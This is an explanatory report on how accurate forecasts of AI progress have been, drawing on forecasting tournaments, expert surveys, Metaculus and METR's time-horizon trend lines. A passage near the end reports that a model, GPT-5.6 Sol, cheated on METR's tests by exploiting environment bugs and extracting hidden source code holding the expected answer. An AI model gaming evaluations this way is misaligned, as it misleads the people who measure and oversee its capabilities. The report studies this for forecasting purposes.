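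The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion. The incentives rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

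By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. QuALITY, one of the tests, measures how well a model understands long texts.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
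| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better, but they also gave each of these outcomes a probability below 50%. If the outcomes are treated as four yes/no questions, the probabilities in the table give Brier scores of about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Someone who always said 50% would have scored 0.25. These scores exaggerate how much the two groups got wrong, because all four outcomes came from the same improvement in language models.

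The superforecasters' errors may have come partly from an outdated baseline. In the first stage, which most of them completed around July 2022, their 95th percentile forecast for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, although Minerva had just reached 50.3%. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have done better simply because they had heard about Minerva in time. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in later stages, but not by enough.

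Discussion didn't always improve the forecasts. According to a reader's comment on Ajeya Cotra's essay, the experts at first forecast a much higher cost than the superforecasters did for the most expensive AI training run in 2030, then lowered their forecasts after the two groups talked. Both groups ended between about $100 million and $180 million. Some had argued that training costs had been stable for years, others that the current increases couldn't last. The question is still open, but Cotra already thought in 2023 that both groups' forecasts were far too low.

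The same participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting too much progress. For 2024, the superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram and the domain experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed about 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their advantage on AI may therefore come partly from a general optimism about the technologies they work on.

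Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far better than a sample of the educated public. But the average individual in either group failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. Such questions favour simple rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

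In *Crowd outperforms projections from historical data in early results*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares a crowd's forecasts of 16 quantities with projections from past data. On a standardised scale, the crowd's mean error was 0.34 and the projections' was 0.56. Yet the crowd was closer on only half of the quantities, so its advantage must have come from avoiding a few large misses. People probably improve most on a trend line when they have a specific reason to expect the trend to break.

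### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The AI Digest survey opened at the end of 2024 and asked people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Its 421 participants followed AI closely, which made it a different sort of contest. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and on X. Nearly three quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Epoch AI's review of the results reports that half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The participants appeared on a leaderboard, under their own names if they wished.

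| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | After o3 | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% | 70% |
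| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

These forecasts were much better than those of 2021. Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of participants' 80% intervals contained the result. This doesn't prove good calibration, because everyone was forecasting the same five numbers and only about a third of participants gave usable intervals. The share for OSWorld may also be too high, because AI Digest later corrected that benchmark's result upwards from 66.3%.

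The large miss was on Cybench. Epoch AI read a few dozen forecasters' explanations and found two likely causes. Some had called the benchmark hard without extrapolating its existing trend. Others had expected AI companies to keep quiet about high scores, because skill at hacking would attract unwelcome attention.

The participants' forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. They had argued that AI companies worked hard to do well on this test, and that scores rise quickly through the middle of the range until they approach the maximum. Epoch thought both arguments were sound, but the many models it had run had together solved 87% of the problems, so the median forecast required a single model to beat all of them combined. A similar check would have helped on RE-Bench, where some people forecast scores above 1.82, the highest average the test's makers thought possible.

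Forecasts of AI's effects and risks were less accurate. The participants expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. About 0.6% did, up from about 0.4%. The median forecasts gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts earn a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% each time. On weapons, many participants had argued that AI would struggle to invent new threats. Epoch thinks they were right about that but underestimated how much AI could help people with only basic training.

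The largest error was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the 80% intervals contained the actual figure.

### Baselines that aged during the survey

OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in December 2024, when the survey was already open. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to about 24%, but AI Digest did not update the reference figures until some weeks after the launch. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 138 people answered before o3 and 275 afterwards. The published median combines the two groups, although they answered from different starting points.

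For FrontierMath, Epoch AI reports that the median forecast before o3 was around 30% below the eventual result and the median after it about 10% above. The combined median of 40% was almost exactly right, partly because these errors cancelled out. The new baseline of 24% was somewhat inflated. It came from OpenAI's own tests, while Epoch, whose measurements settled the question, got nearer 19% for the same model. Forecasters who adopted the new baseline without checking who had measured it would still have been using an inaccurate figure, though a less inaccurate one than before.

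Some people forecast SWE-bench Verified scores from a baseline of 55% when the best score was already 71.7%. This should have made their forecasts too low, but the median forecast was still too high, so an old baseline doesn't always determine the direction of the error.

The revenue question used an outdated baseline. AI Digest gave the current total as $4.7 billion, but that included OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024. By the end of the year, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied growth by a factor of 3.4. Applied to $6.4 billion, the same growth would have produced a forecast of $21.8 billion, which would have been $8.6 billion too low instead of $14.4 billion. The outdated baseline therefore accounts for about 40% of the error.

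This calculation assumes that people multiplied the figure they were given. Many participants said they expected revenue to double or triple, so Epoch also tried tripling the correct baseline, which gives $19.2 billion and removes only about 22% of the error. Most of the error remains under either assumption. Revenue grew by a factor of nearly 4.8 in one year, considerably more than participants had expected. Some may also have confused annualised revenue with the total for the year, but of the 33 who explained their forecasts, nine clearly had the right quantity in mind and only two clearly had the wrong one.

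The problem recurred in a 2026 survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and that METR's results for a new Anthropic model exceeded that figure on 8 May, before the survey closed.

### The 2026 edition

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran their survey again in January 2026. It covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up people's work. The forecasts can't be given a final score until the year is over.

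One question is what the doubling time of METR's time horizon will be, measured at the end of 2026. Traders on the prediction market Manifold have been betting on the same question in *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* In March 2026, they gave an 18% chance to a doubling time under three months, and 17% or 18% to each half-month range from there up to four and a half months. The market's median was therefore just under four months, with about a one-in-seven chance of a doubling time above five and a half months. Under the rules, if METR replaces its set of tasks, the question moves to the new set, provided that it is a clear successor of comparable difficulty.

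The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that coding agents had improved faster over the previous three to five months than the project had forecast, and that new models' time horizons had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024.

### Do forecasters always underestimate AI?

Forecasters underestimated AI progress on language and mathematics benchmarks in 2021 and 2022. The Hypermind crowd, the superforecasters and the AI experts all gave low probabilities to scores that models soon reached. The three groups were largely forecasting the same two tests during the same surge of progress, so their errors are weaker evidence for the common claim that forecasters always underestimate AI than three separate failures would be.

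The claim fails for computing power and publications in the Metaculus tournament, for the 2023 MATH forecasts by Steinhardt and Metaculus, and for SWE-bench Verified and public concern in 2025. People who expect fast progress can also overestimate it. Three members of the AI Futures Project took part in the 2025 survey under their own names and finished 10th, 16th and 41st. Each did worst, relative to other forecasters, on a benchmark where they had predicted too much progress. Epoch AI's reviewer had expected FrontierMath scores to clearly exceed 50% by the end of 2025 and considered even 75% reasonable, but the result was 40.7%.

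The choice of questions affects a contest's results. Researchers usually build a benchmark because current models do badly on it, and a contest usually asks about the best score so far, which can rise but not fall, so any noticeable surprise is likely to be upwards. Questions about when something will happen also distort the results. The mathematical olympiad question could resolve in 2025 because AI had reached gold level. If it hadn't, the question would have stayed open, and forecasters who had expected gold too soon would not yet have been marked wrong. A review of resolved questions will therefore tend to include too many cases of fast progress.

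The 2025 forecasts were far better than those of 2021, but this doesn't show that forecasters in general had improved, because the AI Digest survey attracted people who already expected rapid progress. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark results no more accurately than those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that even these respondents, who were probably more bullish about near-term AI than almost anyone, made revenue forecasts that were too low by nearly half.

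Adding ten points to the survey's median forecast for each of the four benchmarks that use percentages would have reduced the average miss, ignoring its direction, only from 10.1 points to 9.8. The forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld would have improved, but those for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath would have become worse.

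## Surveys that ask the same questions again

Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2040 or 2060, but researchers can ask people the same question at intervals and see whether the answers change. Unlike a single survey, a repeated one shows which way respondents' beliefs are moving and how fast, which helps a reader judge whether an old result is still worth using.

### Why the same people should answer twice

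Suppose the average answer to a survey question is 7.9 one year and 8.1 the next. If different people answered each time, the rise may not reflect any change of mind. Even when researchers recruit both groups in the same way, chance affects who replies. In a matched panel, the same people answer both times. This removes much of the noise, because people who gave high answers the first time usually give high answers again.

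Let σ be the spread of answers between people, n the number of respondents in each round, and ρ the correlation between a person's two answers. The standard error of the average change, meaning the typical error due to chance, is

σ × √(2(1 − ρ)/n)

If two survey rounds each have 200 respondents and the standard deviation of answers is 1.5 points, the standard error of the change in the average depends on who responds. With separate samples, the two rounds are uncorrelated and the standard error is 0.15 points, so chance could easily produce a rise of 0.20. If the same 200 people answer twice and their answers have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to 0.07, and chance would rarely produce a rise that large.

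People drop out of a panel, and those who stay may be the ones who follow AI most closely. Answering questions about AI every month may also make them think harder about it than their colleagues do.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel of this kind in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of about 1,400 members of the American public and over 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. The panel also has 60 superforecasters.

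One question from the first wave, in summer 2025, was about AI's impact on society by 2040. Panelists spread their probabilities over the levels of a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question in April and May 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times.

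| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

About 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised theirs by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point. Surveying two separate samples would have shown the small average rise, but not how many people had changed their forecasts in each direction.

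A small average change can also look large when researchers report only each expert's top choice. Among the matched experts, the share who thought level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. An expert who went from thinking level 7 slightly more likely than level 8 to thinking the reverse adds as much to that increase as one whose view changed completely.

### Near-term forecasts that events overtook

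In the same wave, panelists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of 2026. At the time of the survey, the best published figure was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already above the public's median and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year remaining.

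The experts' median forecast implied that the 80% horizon would double about every seven months. With a doubling time of four months, which is roughly what traders on Manifold expected for METR's headline measure, the best figure at the end of the year would be about 6.4 hours. Benjamin Todd, a writer on the panel, forecast 6 hours, and in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) he considers that forecast on track.

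Panelists also estimated when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes about 1.2 doublings, so the experts' two medians imply that the doubling time would lengthen from seven months to about three years right after 2026. Medians from separate questions needn't fit together exactly, but this mismatch is large. Many panelists may have used the recent trend for the nearer question and a vaguer sense of what was plausible for the farther one.

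The panel did worse on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. Todd forecast a best score of 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast from experts, superforecasters or the public. AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. He was again more optimistic than most on FrontierMath, expecting a best score of 32% by the end of 2026. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Only 23% of the panel's experts had expected models to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030.

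Forecasters also underestimated AI use and revenue. According to Todd, most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

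Todd was writing in October 2026, when forecasts for December could already have proved too low but most could not yet have proved too high. His tally therefore leans towards cases of fast progress, as early reviews of forecasts tend to. Even so, the forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro and FrontierMath were much too low, as models had already passed them by wide margins.

### Later waves and conditional questions

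By early July 2026, the institute had run two more waves, one on the risks of AI and one on its benefits, but had reported no new dates for general AI. In the wave on risks, which closed on 10 June, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 25% chance by 2028. Two days later, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that this didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models. Readers who saw only that the question was still open wouldn't know how close events had come to settling it.

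Many questions in these waves are conditional on how fast AI progresses up to 2030. The median expert puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives median forecasts for US life expectancy in 2100 of 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. Conditional forecasts should stay useful for longer, since someone who learns that progress is faster than expected can give more weight to the rapid-progress figure without a new survey.

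### The AI Impacts surveys

The longest-running series comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley led by Katja Grace. Since 2016, it has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In the main question, respondents estimate when high-level machine intelligence will be feasible, whether or not anyone has adopted it. The group's *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents also estimate when machines will be able to do every occupation. The table shows when the combined forecasts reach a 50% probability.

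| Answers collected | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| Summer 2022 | about 740 | 2059 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the survey estimate for high-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years away to 18 in eight years. The passage of time accounts for eight years of that 27-year drop, and changed answers account for the other 19.

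The largest drop, of twelve years, came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. New evidence is the obvious explanation, because OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the interval, but the respondents also changed. The 2022 sample came from two conferences, and only 45 of its roughly 740 respondents had answered in 2016. In 2023, AI Impacts drew on six conferences and journals. The forecast dates alone therefore can't establish how much of the drop came from people changing their minds. The further drop of five years by December 2024 is better evidence of a real change, since AI Impacts again used six publication venues.

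None of the samples represents the whole field. For the latest survey, AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses and received answers from about a tenth. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in these venues. These people may learn of new results before anyone else, but they also have a financial interest in optimism.

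### Milestones and the distant date

The surveys also covered 32 narrower milestones, some of which AI has since reached. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the essayist Scott Alexander compared the median forecasts from 2016 and 2022 with what had happened by 2023. He stresses that deciding when AI reached a milestone is partly a matter of judgement.

| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Achieved |
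|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python algorithms | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Beat the best human players of Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |

By Alexander's count, the 2016 forecasts were too early for six milestones and too late for six. The 2022 forecasts were too late for all nine that AI had reached when he wrote. AI had reached three of those nine before the survey, so respondents predicted future dates for things it could already do. Perhaps they assumed nobody would ask about a solved problem. But ChatGPT reached five more three months after the survey ended, and respondents had expected those to take between four and ten years.

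The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved only from 2061 to 2059 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Alexander suggests that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as six for something hard but not impossible, and give the same number whenever they are asked. Milestone dates moved later by a median of three years between the surveys, halfway between the six years expected if respondents did this consistently and the zero expected if they kept to fixed dates. The habit did little harm in 2016, when six years happened to be about right for many tasks, but by 2022 some of those tasks were only months away.

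The definition also helps keep the distant date stable, because a date for every task depends on the slowest ones. Suppose someone expects machines to master most kinds of work by 2035 and the last few by 2060. If she then learns that machines will master most kinds by 2028, she can still give 2060 as her date for every task. Angry Birds shows how hard it can be to predict which tasks will be slowest. Researchers expected it to be among the first games machines mastered, yet by 2023 machines could write the history essay and still hadn't mastered Angry Birds. A stable date for high-level machine intelligence is therefore weak evidence about whether the respondents' near-term forecasts are any good.

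### The dates on Metaculus

Forecasters on Metaculus can revise their estimates at any time, and their dates for general AI have moved both earlier and later. To count as "weakly general AI" in the site's question, a single system must pass the SAT (an American university entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games, among other things. According to Alexander, the median forecast started at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3, rose by about 15 years and fell again in April 2022. That second fall followed a Google paper on a model called PaLM, and the paper mainly confirmed that larger models kept improving as expected. ChatGPT and GPT-4 barely affected the date.

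The median forecast on Metaculus moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, even though models improved a great deal in those months. On 26 July 2026, the site's list of questions showed a median of 23 August 2028, from about 1,800 forecasters. A stricter question about the first general AI system had a median in October 2032.

When a repeated survey gives a later median date for an event, part of the delay is automatic, because the earliest possible dates have passed without it. If a forecaster gave a 20% chance that the event would happen by a date that has now passed, and her views haven't otherwise changed, her new median is the date that used to be her 60th percentile.

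The question's rules may also make the forecast date later. One leading Metaculus forecaster said he worried less about whether an AI could pass all the tests than about whether any single AI would take them. If no company runs one system through all the tests, the question can stay open long after an AI could pass them. The later median is therefore weak evidence that AI has progressed more slowly than forecasters expected.

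### How wording and definitions move the median

The two AI Impacts dates show how much wording can matter. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but in the latest survey it is 56 years later. That gap is almost three times the 19-year shift in the date for tasks since 2016. Grace's team isn't sure why the gap is so large.

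Answers also depend on whether the survey asks for a year or a probability. In 2016, researchers asked for the year when AI would have a 50% chance of sorting unfamiliar images into classes said 2020. Those asked for a probability for 2026 also said 50%, even though that date was six years later. AI Impacts uses both forms because neither is obviously right. Its analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement.

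AI Impacts made only a few changes to the wording, so wording can't account for much of the movement within the series. It matters far more in comparisons between different surveys. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute uses an unusually demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). A commercially available system must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

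The median expert in the 2026 wave gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier. The superforecasters' median under the same condition was 2047. People often quote 2050 without the condition. Multiplying the two expert medians gives a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and the unconditional probability doesn't reach 50% until about 2057.

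A survey that used a looser definition of AGI got very different answers. In October 2026, the publication Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research, defining AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The sample is small and the respondents differ from the institute's panel, so the definition may not explain the whole difference. Still, the surveys were only five months apart, and news over that period would not normally move the typical answer by two decades.

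### The lag between survey and publication

AI Impacts collected answers for its 2023 survey in October and published them about three months later in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The latest edition took 21 months, from December 2024 to September 2026. In July 2025, Grace wrote in reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) that the new results should be out soon, but they appeared more than a year later.

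AI advanced especially quickly in mathematics between the survey and its publication. According to Todd, the median respondent in December 2024 expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, the same month the survey came out. Mathematicians have not yet validated the proof, and doing so could take years. If the proof is correct, the median forecast was about 28 years too late.

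Portfolio warns that its survey data are more than 18 months old but adds that this doesn't reduce their importance. That may be fair for data on what worries researchers, but it is hard to defend for a forecast date like 2042, which had moved by five years in the previous 14 months. If it had kept moving at that rate, it would have reached about 2034 by publication. But the Metaculus median moved to a later date during part of the same period, so a reader can't safely extend the trend to work out what researchers believe now.

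A shorter delay helps only until the next major result. On 5 November 2026, METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, judging by scores on well-specified tests, and that help from AI models was the main reason. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't tell how far the report should change their forecasts. All responses to the surveys described here predate the report.

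## Trend lines fitted to benchmark scores

Instead of surveying opinions, a forecaster can fit a line to past benchmark scores and extend it. She still has to choose which test to use, which models to include, where to start the line and whether to make it straight, so the method is less objective than it looks. Two people who choose differently can start from the same scores and make forecasts for the next year that differ by a factor of five.

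### How METR estimates a time horizon and its doubling time

METR introduced its time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The estimate takes four steps:

1. METR measures how long each task takes skilled people. The original 170 tasks took between a couple of seconds and eight hours. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, METR paid people extra for speed or success and defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. One very slow person affects a geometric mean less than an ordinary average.
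2. Each model attempts each task about eight times, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains.
3. METR fits the success curve to the logarithm of the task's length and reads off the 50% horizon.
4. METR takes the models that set a record when they came out, plots the logarithm of their horizons against their release dates, and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

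The curve in the third step can be written as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task's length in human working time, h is the 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve can be very shallow. METR at first gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.58. The model would then succeed on 71% of one-hour tasks and still on 30% of 20-hour tasks.

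With a curve this shallow, a small change in the success rate causes a large change in the horizon. If Opus 4.5 had succeeded on 55% instead of 50% of tasks at its estimated horizon, with the same slope β, its horizon would have been about 40% longer.

### What the slope implies a year ahead

METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions a possible speed-up in 2024, to a doubling every four months. The essay *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* points out that only six data points supported the early signs of a speed-up. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the series with a revised set of tasks, which it called Time Horizon 1.1. The table gives the doubling times, with METR's confidence intervals in brackets where it published them.

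| Models included | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the top right figure still uses their old values. Starting the trend line later makes progress look faster but leaves fewer models to support the estimate.

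If a horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every d days, it will be h₀ × 2^(t/d) after t days. The next table starts from five hours, roughly Opus 4.5's horizon at the end of 2025.

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 16 hours | 54 hours |
| 131 days | 34 hours | 238 hours |
| 4 months | 40 hours | 320 hours |
| 89 days | 86 hours | 1,470 hours |

The two-year forecasts range from a little over one 40-hour working week to about 37. Rounding also changes the forecasts slightly. METR describes 196 days as seven months, though it is closer to six and a half, and using the unrounded figure raises the one-year forecast from 16 hours to 18.

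Later estimates of the doubling time are mostly close to four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) put it at 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) also gave roughly four months. The 89-day slope may be partly due to its short window.

*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. A company can multiply a small budget item by ten much more easily than a large one. A trend line fitted to scores from the years when this spending grew rapidly won't show when that growth will slow.

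### How revisions change the record

Time Horizon 1.1 raised METR's estimate of the rate of AI progress since 2023 by about 20%, with no contribution from new models. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed another 53, mostly because of confusing descriptions, easily exploited loopholes or scoring errors. The estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Between the earlier of those GPT-4 versions (March 2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025), the old values imply that the time horizon doubled every 188 days, and the new ones imply every 148 days.

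METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It considers the new set an improvement, and the change in the trend was within the old margin of error. But anyone comparing an old forecast with a new value has to allow for the change of tasks.

There are also too few long tasks. The revision raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the length of the rest. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 narrowed, but still ran from just under 3 hours to about 12. METR publishes current values on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. If horizons double every four months, a five-hour horizon will reach 16 hours in less than seven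 months.

METR corrected the series again in March 2026, when *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* lowered the time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or a little over a month of progress at a four-month doubling time.

Cheating had a much larger effect on one model's result. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, before its release, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its horizon is 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores the attempts that involved cheating. If horizons double every four months, the gap between 11 and 71 hours equals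 nearly 11 months of progress, and the gap between 11 and 270 hours equals a year and a half.

A high score obtained by cheating doesn't show that a model can do the work, so there is a case for counting attempts that involve cheating as failures. But the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may make its time horizon too low. A trend line fitted to the other models can't determine which value to use.

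Errors that affect every model equally distort the trend less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. METR treats those times as exact and ignores failed human attempts. Including the failures lengthened the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every horizon is too short by the same factor, correcting them all moves the trend line up without changing its slope.

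ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that might change the slope. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they really are. The horizons of recent models would then be too short compared with those of older models, and progress would have been faster than METR's line shows. (AI wrote almost all of the code for this reanalysis, which appeared on 29 November 2026.)

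### METR's newest tasks

METR published an updated assessment on 20 November 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes new tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and others that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

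These figures allow a rough check on the one-year forecasts. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a little over nine months later. Starting from Opus 4.5's five hours, a seven-month doubling time would have given about 13 hours, a four-month one 25 hours and an 89-day one 45 hours. GPT-6 Astra's working week of about 40 hours is closest to the 89-day forecast. But the two values come from different sets of tasks, and after the cheating problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, a single model is not enough to judge the three forecasts. The check counts most clearly against the seven-month doubling time.

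The results on open-ended tasks were different. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and most of METR's older tasks are of that kind. A trend line can describe those tasks accurately and still mislead someone who wants to know when AI will be able to choose a good research project. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on companies' own research work are also much shorter.

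### An acceleration or a steady trend

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a useful check on METR's series because it doesn't depend on human working times. In April 2024, growth in the best score sped up from about 8 points a year to about 15, and it has been fairly steady since. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score rose by about 15 points a year. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives Epoch's estimate of the pace since late 2024 as 14 points a year, and reports a pace of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index.

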